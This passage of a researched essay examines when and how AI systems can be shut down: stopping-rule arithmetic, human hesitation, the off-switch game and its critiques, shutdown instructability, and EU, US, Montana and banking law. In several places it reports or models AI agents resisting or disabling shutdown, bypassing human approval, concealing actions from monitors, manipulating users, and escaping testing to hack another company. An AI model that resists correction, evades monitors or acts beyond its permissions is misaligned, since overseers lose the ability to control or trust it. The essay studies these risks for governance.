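The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If suppliers would bear €1,500,000 of the €2,000,000 loss, a company that considered only its own €500,000 would wait for a probability of 80% in the second case instead of 20%. A smaller interruption lowers the threshold. Holding all payments for an hour might cost €2,000, which would be worthwhile at a risk of 0.1% if it prevented the full €2,000,000 loss. The administrator could use the hour to find out whether a full shutdown is necessary.

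### Why people hesitate

Some of the best figures on hesitation come from aviation. Airline policy generally requires pilots to go around (abandon the landing and climb away) if the aircraft is unstable on approach, for example because it is flying too fast. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, report that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in only about 3% of those. In 10,000 approaches, that makes 350 to 400 unstable ones and perhaps a dozen go-arounds.

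Going around can also be dangerous. Pilots reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend going around only when continuing is riskier, which is the stopping rule in words. They also suspect that existing guidelines encourage some unnecessary go-arounds, so many of the crews who landed may have been right to land.

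However, an earlier study of 16 years of accidents where aircraft ran off the runway found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. The project's survey of 2,340 pilots suggests why crews continue. They had little awareness of the risks of an unstable approach and thought the official criteria were unrealistic, and their managers paid little attention to whether anyone followed the policy. Pilots are trained and have clear authority to go around, so an office administrator who has never shut down an agent may well hesitate more.

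People can also become too used to automation that works. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* discusses Anthropic's research on its coding agent, Claude Code, which found that users approved 93% of its requests for permission. New users let it work without asking permission at all in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Some of this trust is probably deserved, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* mentions product improvements as one reason for the trend. But someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may not look closely at the next one.

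Unclear authority causes delay even when someone has noticed a problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw warning signs in late May, weeks before the company's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

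People with clear authority to use a stop switch don't always use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a February 2026 accident at a station near Boston, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes. Anyone may use the escalator's marked stop button, but nobody pressed it until a transit employee arrived, although a few riders tried to help. The man died ten days later. The case was unusual, and Perez cites research showing that bystanders intervene in nine out of ten public conflicts. But the accident shows that people who are willing to help may not think of the switch.

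Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. The models found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents left after screening. In many of these cases nobody could have stopped the system, so the figure doesn't measure hesitation. Where a stop was possible in principle, the missing element for economic and informational harms was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to act. For AI agents and physical harms, it was mostly technical.

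There seem to be no good figures on how often fear of blame delays an AI shutdown, but the stopping rule shows why it could be a serious problem. At a threshold of 2.5%, 39 out of 40 shutdowns will turn out to be false alarms, even if the administrator judges every risk correctly. Each false alarm visibly costs the company €50,000, while a disaster that a shutdown prevented is easy to overlook. A manager who reprimands staff for every false alarm encourages them to wait until they are nearly certain, and by then much of the money may be gone.

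### Automatic triggers and false stops

One reply is that an organisation can settle most of the decision in advance. It can name several employees who may stop the agent without asking permission, list the signs that justify stopping it, and promise not to punish anyone for an honest mistake. It can also make pausing the default when nobody is sure. Under OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show in time that the alert is false, so an employee who wants to continue has to find the evidence.

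Software can also raise the alarm or stop the agent by itself. Blajev and Curtis think automated alerts for unstable landing approaches may be the most effective way to improve pilots' decisions, although the pilots still decide whether to abandon the landing.

These measures make false stops more common. Automating the decision removes the hesitation, but the company still depends on the agent, so false stops can be expensive. Suppose the invoice agent fails seriously on one day in 1,000, and an automatic trigger always catches the failure but also goes off on 1% of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days, it will shut the agent down about 11 times, only once for a good reason. If each shutdown costs €50,000, the company spends about €550,000 to avoid a €2,000,000 loss. If each costs €400,000, it spends about €4,400,000 and would be better off without the trigger.

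Real triggers are also likely to miss some failures. Scribner reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, the system caught eight every time and missed 20 every time. Even people may disagree about what a trigger should detect. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), a small study of coding agents, three people used the same instructions to mark where someone should have interrupted an agent, and barely agreed. The study's automatic triggers also did not work as intended. A trigger for a payment above €5,000 is much easier to write than one for an agent whose work has gradually gone wrong.

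A justified stop can be costly too. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted parts of its training after the Hugging Face hack and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. The company described the cost of its new safeguards as great and expected them to increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%. It had never before paused AI development over safety concerns.

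Sudden stops can also hurt people. Anyone at the top of an escalator can press the stop button for no reason, and Perez notes that the jolt may injure riders. Giving more employees the power to stop an agent similarly increases the risk of harm from needless stops, though this risk is usually small for a system that can safely sit idle for an hour.

### The off-switch game

In a talk called *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell said that turning off an AI agent can be expensive, that it can be difficult to know whether to do so, and that the agent may act to prevent its own shutdown. An agent that pursues a fixed goal will usually achieve less of it when it is off, so staying on can help it achieve almost any goal, even if it has no fear of death. In experiments, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

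Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a simple mathematical model to ask when an agent would have a reason to leave its switch alone. The agent's goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but it isn't certain what that is. It is considering one action, and the game proceeds as follows:

1. The agent acts at once without giving the person a chance to intervene, switches itself off, or proposes the action and waits.
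2. If the agent waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off.
3. If the action goes ahead, the agent's score is whatever the action is worth to the person. If not, the score is zero.

Suppose the agent estimates that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If it acts at once, its expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it waits for a person who never makes mistakes, that person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, which raises the expected score to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

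Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The agent keeps its off switch because a shutdown is evidence about what the person wants. If it regarded shutdowns as random, it would not have this reason to keep the switch.

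Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, the expected score from waiting becomes:

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 20 = 9 − 11*e*

This is more than 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18. With a person who is wrong 10% of the time, waiting scores 7.9 and the agent should wait. With one who is wrong 25% of the time, it scores 6.25 and the agent should go ahead without asking. (*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game in a similar way, using one probability for the agent's belief and another for the person's rationality.)

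The agent's confidence matters as much as the person's reliability. If the agent is 99% sure that the action is good, acting scores 9.7 and waiting scores 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so waiting is better only if the person is wrong less than about 2% of the time. Sometimes an agent should be this confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the child switch it off. But an agent that is confident and mistaken will be hard to correct. Designers can't solve this by making the agent doubt everything, because an agent with no idea what people want is of little use to them.

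### Objections to the model

The agent in the game has to value what it can learn from the person, and Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that it might not. An agent may prefer to avoid information that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst outcome, or if it isn't sure it will interpret new evidence correctly, which is a reasonable doubt for any physical machine.

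Neth also shows that even a small rate of human error can sometimes defeat the argument. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel that could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If the answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by not asking.

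A defender can reply that an agent should ignore an answer it has good reason to distrust. Neth accepts that this is sensible if the agent's initial beliefs about people are reasonable. But the game's appeal was that designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, since the agent would let people correct it. If the agent's willingness to accept correction depends on its initial beliefs, designers have to get those beliefs right instead.

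The person in the original game also knows everything the agent knows, which is unlikely when an agent has read ten thousand documents and its supervisor has read three. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, examine what happens when each side has private information. In their example, an AI system has some code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and only the AI system knows whether the code is of the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

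| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI system always asks, the person can judge only by the version. Running unknown code is worth −1 on average on version 1 and +2 on version 2, so the person refuses on version 1 and agrees on version 2, for an overall average payoff of 1. If the AI system instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average payoff is 1.75. Bypassing the person for older code therefore gives a better result, even though both sides have the same goal and neither makes a mistake.

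The problem disappears if the AI system can tell the person everything it has observed, since the person can then safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, made the AI system defer less often.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that, in their game, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about what the person wants. If the agent had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

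All of this assumes an agent that is trying to help and knows it may be wrong about how. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and human intervention as interference. The reassuring result does not apply to such an agent. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Roughly, an agent that expects a better result from staying on, or from being shut down, has a reason to bring that about. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether such results support predictions of catastrophe. An agent with a reason to interfere may also be unable to do so successfully.

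It is also unclear how well these models describe current AI. Neth points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to calculating expected scores. The off-switch game therefore better describes a goal for designers than it predicts what a particular product will do.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out conditions under which a person's power to shut down an AI system guarantees an acceptable result. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It might open a new window when its user tries to leave, or steer the conversation so that the user never wants to leave. A good off switch would help with the new window but not with the steering.

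They call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the system always shuts down when the person asks, and so do any sub-agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for a shutdown whenever the available information makes continuing look worse than stopping. The system must not undermine this ability, for instance through deception or threats.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down does no harm on average, measured against a level that the person considers acceptable.

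Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the system does no harm on average. A vigilant person asks the system to shut down whenever continuing looks worse than a shutdown, and an obedient system does so. The expected result is therefore at least as good as shutting the system down every time, which caution ensures is acceptable.

Vigilance is essentially the stopping rule from the invoice example, except that it also allows unnecessary shutdowns. The administrator who lets the agent run at a risk of 10%, because stopping would cost €400,000, is still being vigilant, and the agent may be perfectly obedient. But caution has failed if the company regards a loss of €50,000 as acceptable and one of €400,000 as unacceptable.

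Carey and Everitt included caution to rule out an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. A company can also make an agent indispensable by laying off its clerks, without any scheming by the agent.

These conditions are hard to meet. Vigilance requires someone to supervise the system constantly and without fail, because a single lapse could allow serious harm. Caution and vigilance both depend on what is truly good for the person, which designers can't write down in full. If they could, they could build a system to pursue it and would have much less need for a switch. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as training systems to prefer actions with small or reversible effects, and having other AI systems debate a plan's merits so that the person can judge it better.

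The conditions also leave room for some manipulation. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a system cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person might still be right to let it continue. Shutdown instructability also depends on the person in charge as well as the software, so a provider couldn't certify it before selling an agent. The same invoice agent could meet all the conditions under an experienced clerk and fail them under a successor who doesn't recognise a suspicious payment.

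## Does the law require that people can stop the system and resume the task?

A company that has laid off its clerks may be unwilling to switch off its invoice agent, even if the law requires a switch and the switch works perfectly. Lawmakers who want people to be able to take a task back need to require both that the system can be stopped and, separately, that the task can still be done without it. Laws and bills on automated systems mostly deal with stopping. Examples are the EU's requirement that trading firms have kill functionality and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the United States. Requirements to keep the task doable without the system are much rarer, but banks in the EU already face a version of this for the computing services they buy.

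### Who has to build the switch

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and the AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that pays supplier invoices probably isn't high-risk, so the Act's rules on stopping a system wouldn't cover it.

Suppose instead that a company buys an AI system to sort 5,000 job applications. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people with this job must be able to do several things, including:

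- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output (paragraph 4(d))
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state (paragraph 4(e))

The stop procedure provides revocation. The further requirement of a safe state is demanding, and many kill switches would not meet it. Overriding an output is a form of outcome control. If the system rejects a good applicant, a recruiter can put the application back in the pile. But reversing an output doesn't necessarily undo its effects, because the applicant may have taken another job by then.

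The provider can meet these requirements by building a measure into the system, when this is technically feasible, by identifying a measure for the deployer to put in place, or both. The stop can therefore be a written procedure instead of a button. For example, the provider might instruct the deployer to cancel the system's credentials and then check for scheduled jobs. This flexibility is sensible, because the deployer controls several layers of the system that the provider can't reach. However, a written procedure is only useful if somebody at the deployer has read it and can carry it out quickly.

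Article 14 also requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could argue, probably correctly, that a system that only ranks applications needs a simpler stop mechanism than one that controls a medical device.

### Who has to be there to use it

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use.

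The Act can require the company to stop using its system, but Article 26 doesn't cover who then reads the 5,000 applications. At six minutes each, one recruiter would need 500 hours to read them, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work. A company with one competent overseer might comply fully with the article and still be unable to fill its vacancies.

The duty to provide competent oversight may help indirectly. Someone who can interpret a ranking of applicants and knows when to override it must know something about choosing applicants, so the company will have to keep some of this skill. But the company can largely decide how many such people to keep, because Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. Overseeing a system also doesn't give people much practice at doing the whole job.

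Other parts of Article 26 could help people resume the task, but don't require that they be able to. Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and these could show a recruiter which applications the system had already assessed. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This gives staff some warning that their work may change, but doesn't oblige the employer to keep those staff.

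The Act requires the most human involvement when a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces from a camera. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. Law enforcement, border control, migration and asylum authorities are exempt if this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Where the rule applies, it preserves the skill of checking a match, but if the system were off, the same two people couldn't search a railway station for a face.

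Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires people to resume a task after a stop, and nothing else in the Act appears to. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one possible way to make a system robust, but the backup could be another machine. The Act's rule on "AI literacy" doesn't require people to be able to resume the task either, because it concerns understanding AI rather than working without it. The 2026 amendments also weakened that rule, so companies that once had to ensure their staff were sufficiently literate in AI now have to take measures to support this, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains.

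### The rules do not apply yet

The same amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The original date was 2 August 2026. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), just six days before the deadline. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new dates:

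| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as one that screens job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* lists the same dates for the deployer's duties. Until December 2027, then, the company with 5,000 applications has no duty under either article to have a stop procedure or anyone competent to use it. The EU's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

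The Omnibus moves AI in factory machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendments. The Commission must instead copy the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into the rules on machinery. Article 26 is not among the provisions the guide lists for copying. A machine builder will therefore have to provide human oversight, but the factory may not have the AI Act's duty to assign competent people to it.

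### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seems closer to a duty to keep people in the work. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that the law authorises. Where an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

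A right to human intervention protects individuals one at a time. A lender's AI system might decide 10,000 loan applications a month. If 1% of applicants ask for human intervention and each case takes half an hour, the lender needs 50 hours of staff time a month, which one part-time employee could provide. If the lender shuts the system down, people must decide all 10,000 applications. At half an hour each, that takes 5,000 hours a month, or 34 employees who each work 150 hours.

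The right has some value as a fallback, because the lender must keep someone who can reconsider a loan and has the authority to change the result. That person could also help train others. But Article 22 doesn't require the lender to keep the other 33 employees. It also doesn't cover most of the tasks that companies give to AI agents, such as paying suppliers or maintaining software, because these seldom involve significant decisions about individuals. And a lender can avoid the article by having a person make each decision with advice from the system, as long as the person is genuinely involved.

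### Switching off a weapon

Military policy also focuses on the ability to stop a system. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, as well as less independent ones. It binds the department's organisations but isn't an act of Congress.

The directive requires "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also require the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. This limit is automatic and applies even if nobody tries to deactivate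 the weapon.

The directive also calls for training and tactics suited to each system, but its policy section has no general requirement that troops be able to do the job without the weapon. For some weapons, such a requirement would make little sense. The directive has a simpler approval process for certain supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against very fast attacks or many missiles at once. A crew may be right to switch off such a system if it starts firing at the wrong targets, but they can't shoot down the incoming missiles by hand. They need another defensive system, or they need to be out of the missiles' path.

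### What Montana took out of its bill

A Montana bill briefly contained both duties. Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), introduced by state senator Daniel Zolnikov, was mainly about limiting government power. It created a "right to compute", under which the state and its cities could restrict people's use of computers only if demonstrably necessary for a compelling public interest. But section 4 set requirements for critical infrastructure controlled wholly or partly by an AI system.

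The deployer had to be able to disable the AI system's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". It had to consider the disruption that a full shutdown might cause. It also needed a policy that included a fallback mechanism and a plan for continuing to operate without the AI system, and it had to review and test that policy every year.

The Montana Legislature removed all of this before passing the bill. The law is now section 2-10-205 of the state code, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

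| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | The deployer must be able to disable it and return to human control | Not required |
| Working without it | The deployer must have a fallback and a plan to continue operations | Not required |
| Testing | Every year | Not required |
| Risk management policy | Must include the fallback and the plan | Must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework |
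| Systems covered | Any AI system that controls critical infrastructure | Only "critical" AI systems |

The deployer has to develop the policy "after deploying the system", so a power company could apparently start using an AI system before it has a policy for managing the risks. A plan that the company has prepared under federal requirements is also enough. The law only requires the policy to consider guidance such as NIST's risk management framework. That framework recommends ways to disengage or deactivate an AI system, so a careful company might install a switch anyway.

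The law also covers fewer systems. The final text of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) defines a critical AI system as one that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one. The Act doesn't define a consequential decision, and it excludes systems intended for "a narrow procedural task". A water plant operator might argue that adjusting a valve is such a task.

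Another change could make it harder to restore the deleted duty. The original bill listed being able to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control as an example of a compelling public interest. The final version replaced this example with developing a risk management policy. A Montana city that now required a shutdown switch would have to justify the restriction without that example, although the list isn't exhaustive.

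Some later accounts describe the deleted duty as law. The bill's final version may have contributed to the confusion, because its last page has the old and new wording of the title side by side. In a plain-text copy, the Act appears to be about "requiring shutdown capabilities a risk management policy". Anyone adapting Montana's Act for another state should check which version they are copying.

Even the original bill left difficult questions open. It set no penalty and didn't define a reasonable amount of time, which might be seconds for a power grid and hours for a reservoir. Although it required a return to human control, the fallback could have been an older computer program with one operator watching it. Still, it would have required infrastructure companies to test whether they could manage without AI, which the enacted version doesn't.

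### What banks must plan for when they outsource

Organisations that handed work to outside suppliers faced a similar problem long before AI agents. A bank that pays another company to run its payment system may lose the staff and knowledge to run it itself. If the supplier fails or the two companies fall out, the bank can end the contract, but its customers still expect their payments to go through. Outsourcing law therefore has fairly detailed rules on how to leave a supplier.

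The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial companies. It covers the computing services they buy from outside, which would normally include access to a provider's AI model. If a service supports a critical or important function, Article 28(8) requires the company to have an exit strategy. The company must be able to end the contract without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients.

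Article 28(8) requires the company to prepare the following:

1. It identifies alternatives to the current supplier.
2. It plans how to remove the service and its data from the supplier and move them to another supplier or back in-house.
3. It documents the exit plan, tests it sufficiently and reviews it periodically.
4. It has contingency measures to keep the business running if the supplier fails or the service deteriorates.

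The contract must also provide for an adequate transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the company moves away from it. Before signing, the company must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) also requires each contract to have its own realistic exit plan, based on plausible scenarios. The company must account for long interruptions and for the contract ending unexpectedly.

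These rules are far more demanding than anything in the AI Act about working without a system. A bank can't satisfy them by showing that it can cancel a password. But neither text sets out exactly how to test an exit plan or how often, so a bank might just hold a meeting to talk through the plan.

The required transition period is of limited use in an emergency, because it depends on the old supplier being able to continue safely for a while, whereas a kill switch is meant to stop the system at once. When Anthropic had to switch off two models in June 2026, for example, a transition period in a customer's contract would have made no difference. Contingency measures matter more then, since they have to work without the supplier's help.

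DORA takes this problem into account when a supervisor wants the service to stop. As a last resort, a national authority can require financial companies to suspend their use of a critical supplier whose risks remain unresolved. But the authority must consider whether the suspension would endanger the companies' operations, and must give them the time they need to carry out their exit plans.

### The French reversibility clause

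French outsourcing contracts commonly cover the end of the relationship in a *clause de réversibilité*. "Reversibility" here means handing the service over so that someone else can perform it. This is closer to resuming a task than to undoing what the supplier has done, for example by recalling a payment.

Liard (2010), writing in a French banking magazine, explains that the supplier generally has to draw up and carry out a reversibility plan, which lists the tasks needed for the client or a third party to take over the service. France's standard terms for public IT contracts also include a reversibility clause, though the parties can depart from it. Lefevre and Benabdel (2022) warn that even with this clause, the parties need a separate plan that settles matters such as the length and cost of the handover.

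The law firm Derriennic's checklist, *Clause de réversibilité dans les contrats IT* (2022), suggests asking three questions before signing an IT contract. Will the outgoing supplier have to maintain the same level of service during the handover? Is its technology standard, or could it prevent a third party from taking over? Is the technology compatible with other systems?

The company with four clerks and an invoice agent could use the same questions. Its contract might require the agent's vendor to export all unpaid invoices and notes on disputes in a format that opens in an ordinary spreadsheet, and might also set a handover period. If the company needs 60 working days, or about 84 calendar days, to find 22 more clerks, a 30-day handover would be much too short. A 90-day handover would give it time to find the clerks but less than a week to train them before the agent stopped.

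However, unlike ordinary outsourcing, delegating a task to an AI system may leave no people who know how to do it. When a company outsources its invoices to another firm, the clerks who process them can explain the work to their successors, and European employment law sometimes transfers those clerks to whoever takes over the contract. An AI vendor can hand over records and instructions, but it is unlikely to give away its model, and nobody on its staff may ever have processed the company's invoices.

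### Another supplier or the company's own people

DORA and the French clause both allow the work to go to another supplier instead of the client's own staff. Even a service that returns in-house may run on the client's computers with hardly anyone involved. The Commission's regulation requires financial companies to keep the skills to oversee the contract and the service, but not the skills to do the work by hand. The AI Act similarly requires competent overseers but sets no requirement for the people who would replace the system.

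There are good reasons for this. A bank's customers want their salaries to arrive and mostly don't mind whether a person or a program sends them. Legally requiring enough clerks for every automated task would be extremely expensive, and useless for work such as checking card payments in a fraction of a second. A second supplier can often restore the service faster and better than people who are out of practice.

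The case for requiring that people can resume the task is strongest when the alternatives might fail together. A bank could replace one AI provider with another if the first went bankrupt, but it might not be able to if both providers' models had the same weakness, relied on the same data centres or came under the same government order. DORA partly anticipates this by making companies consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier or on several closely connected ones. But two unrelated AI companies could still have to switch off their models in the same week, and the bank then couldn't move its work from one to the other, even if it had documented and tested a plan to do so.

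## Who may order a shutdown, and what limits that power?

If two unrelated AI companies switched off their models in the same week, the most likely reason would be a government order. US officials have already given one company such an order, and several politicians want clearer powers to give more. Deployers and providers can also stop an AI system on their own initiative, but the law limits each differently.

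### Deployers, providers and governments

A deployer can generally stop using an AI system whenever it likes. The company with the invoice agent can cancel the agent's credentials without anyone's permission, although it may still owe the vendor a subscription fee. But this right covers only the company's own use, and it can be hard to exercise when the AI is a feature of another company's software. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Monique Bhargava says that large companies don't always know when a vendor has turned on such a feature, and can't shut down a system that runs on the vendor's computers. Some companies now want contracts that give them a way to stop it.

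The provider can withdraw the system from everyone. Whether the provider must then pay damages depends mostly on its contracts, which commonly let it suspend service for security reasons or to comply with the law.

A government can order a deployer or a provider to stop, but only if a law authorises the order. An order to a deployer stops one organisation's use of the system, while an order to a provider can cut off thousands of organisations that the officials don't know about.

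Governments also deploy AI systems, and they dislike letting others control whether those systems can be shut down. In early June 2026, the Trump administration issued a memorandum on AI and national security. It told agencies to make sure that no company could, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable an AI system that US personnel depend on, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A week later, the administration made Anthropic cut off allied governments, many of which were using its Mythos model to find weaknesses in critical systems.

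### Export law as a kill switch

The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the June directive on foreign nationals, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. The department did not publish its legal reasoning. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which control exports of sensitive goods and technology. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

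It is less clear what a provider exports when a foreigner uses its model. The regulations fit a model's weights best, because these are the numbers someone would need to run their own copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. The government could instead treat dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack, as exports. To justify a ban on all foreign use, it would then have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block those answers, a claim the company disputed.

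The broadest theory is that any remote use of a model is an export. Rozenshtein considers this far from clear, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the directive an unprecedented use of export control law. Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing, so it never put these questions to a court.

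The directive was aimed only at foreigners, but it also cut off Americans. CEPA, a think tank that studies US-European relations, argues that a measure meant to stop cyberattacks hurt the people who defend against them.

Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a process for doing so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal two days before the directive. He wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

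### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Lieu and Moran's U.S. House bill would create a power written specifically for AI, though it wouldn't stop officials from using export law again. The sponsors' copy, dated 13 July, gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency.

The bill applies to a company that operates a powerful AI system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others, but only if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A system counts as powerful if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The department would update these definitions every year. The current definitions exclude the company with the invoice agent because it uses the agent only for its own work.

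Each company that the bill covers would need to be able to stop the model's computation, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary could order it to take such action after any of these incidents:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
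- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind of incident requires a minimum amount of harm. Read literally, the last kind could include an office agent that starts negotiating with suppliers without being asked. The main safeguard is that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". For the negotiating agent, that might mean suspending one account, if the Secretary acted at all.

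The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power or disabling one capability. The department would have to consider requiring companies to build these in, for use when there is credible evidence that an incident may happen. The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident had already occurred, so couldn't use this power to prevent a first incident, however strong the warning signs.

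This condition makes it doubtful that the power would have covered the events that prompted the bill. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu presents the bill as a response to the June directive and OpenAI's escaped models. In June, however, the government was worried about what people might do with a jailbreak, which doesn't clearly match any incident on the list. OpenAI's models did escape and attack another company, but they were being tested, and the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing". A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the models got out, because the bill's main example of such testing is red-teaming, which it defines as requiring a controlled environment.

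### From the order to the courtroom

A company that received an order would have to act on it and, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating data. It would also have to tell operators and users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. This duty begins only once the order is issued, so a hospital might get the notice after the system it uses has shut down. The department would then check that the company had complied and report to Congress.

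If the company received the order at noon on a Monday, it would have until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five more days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. The request to the Secretary would not suspend the order, and the bill sets no expiration date for orders.

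There is a good reason not to suspend the order during an appeal, since a company could otherwise keep a dangerous system running for up to a week just by filing a petition. But a mistaken order would also do damage for a week. If the invoice company's agent depended on the model, its four clerks would fall behind by another 4,800 invoices in five working days.

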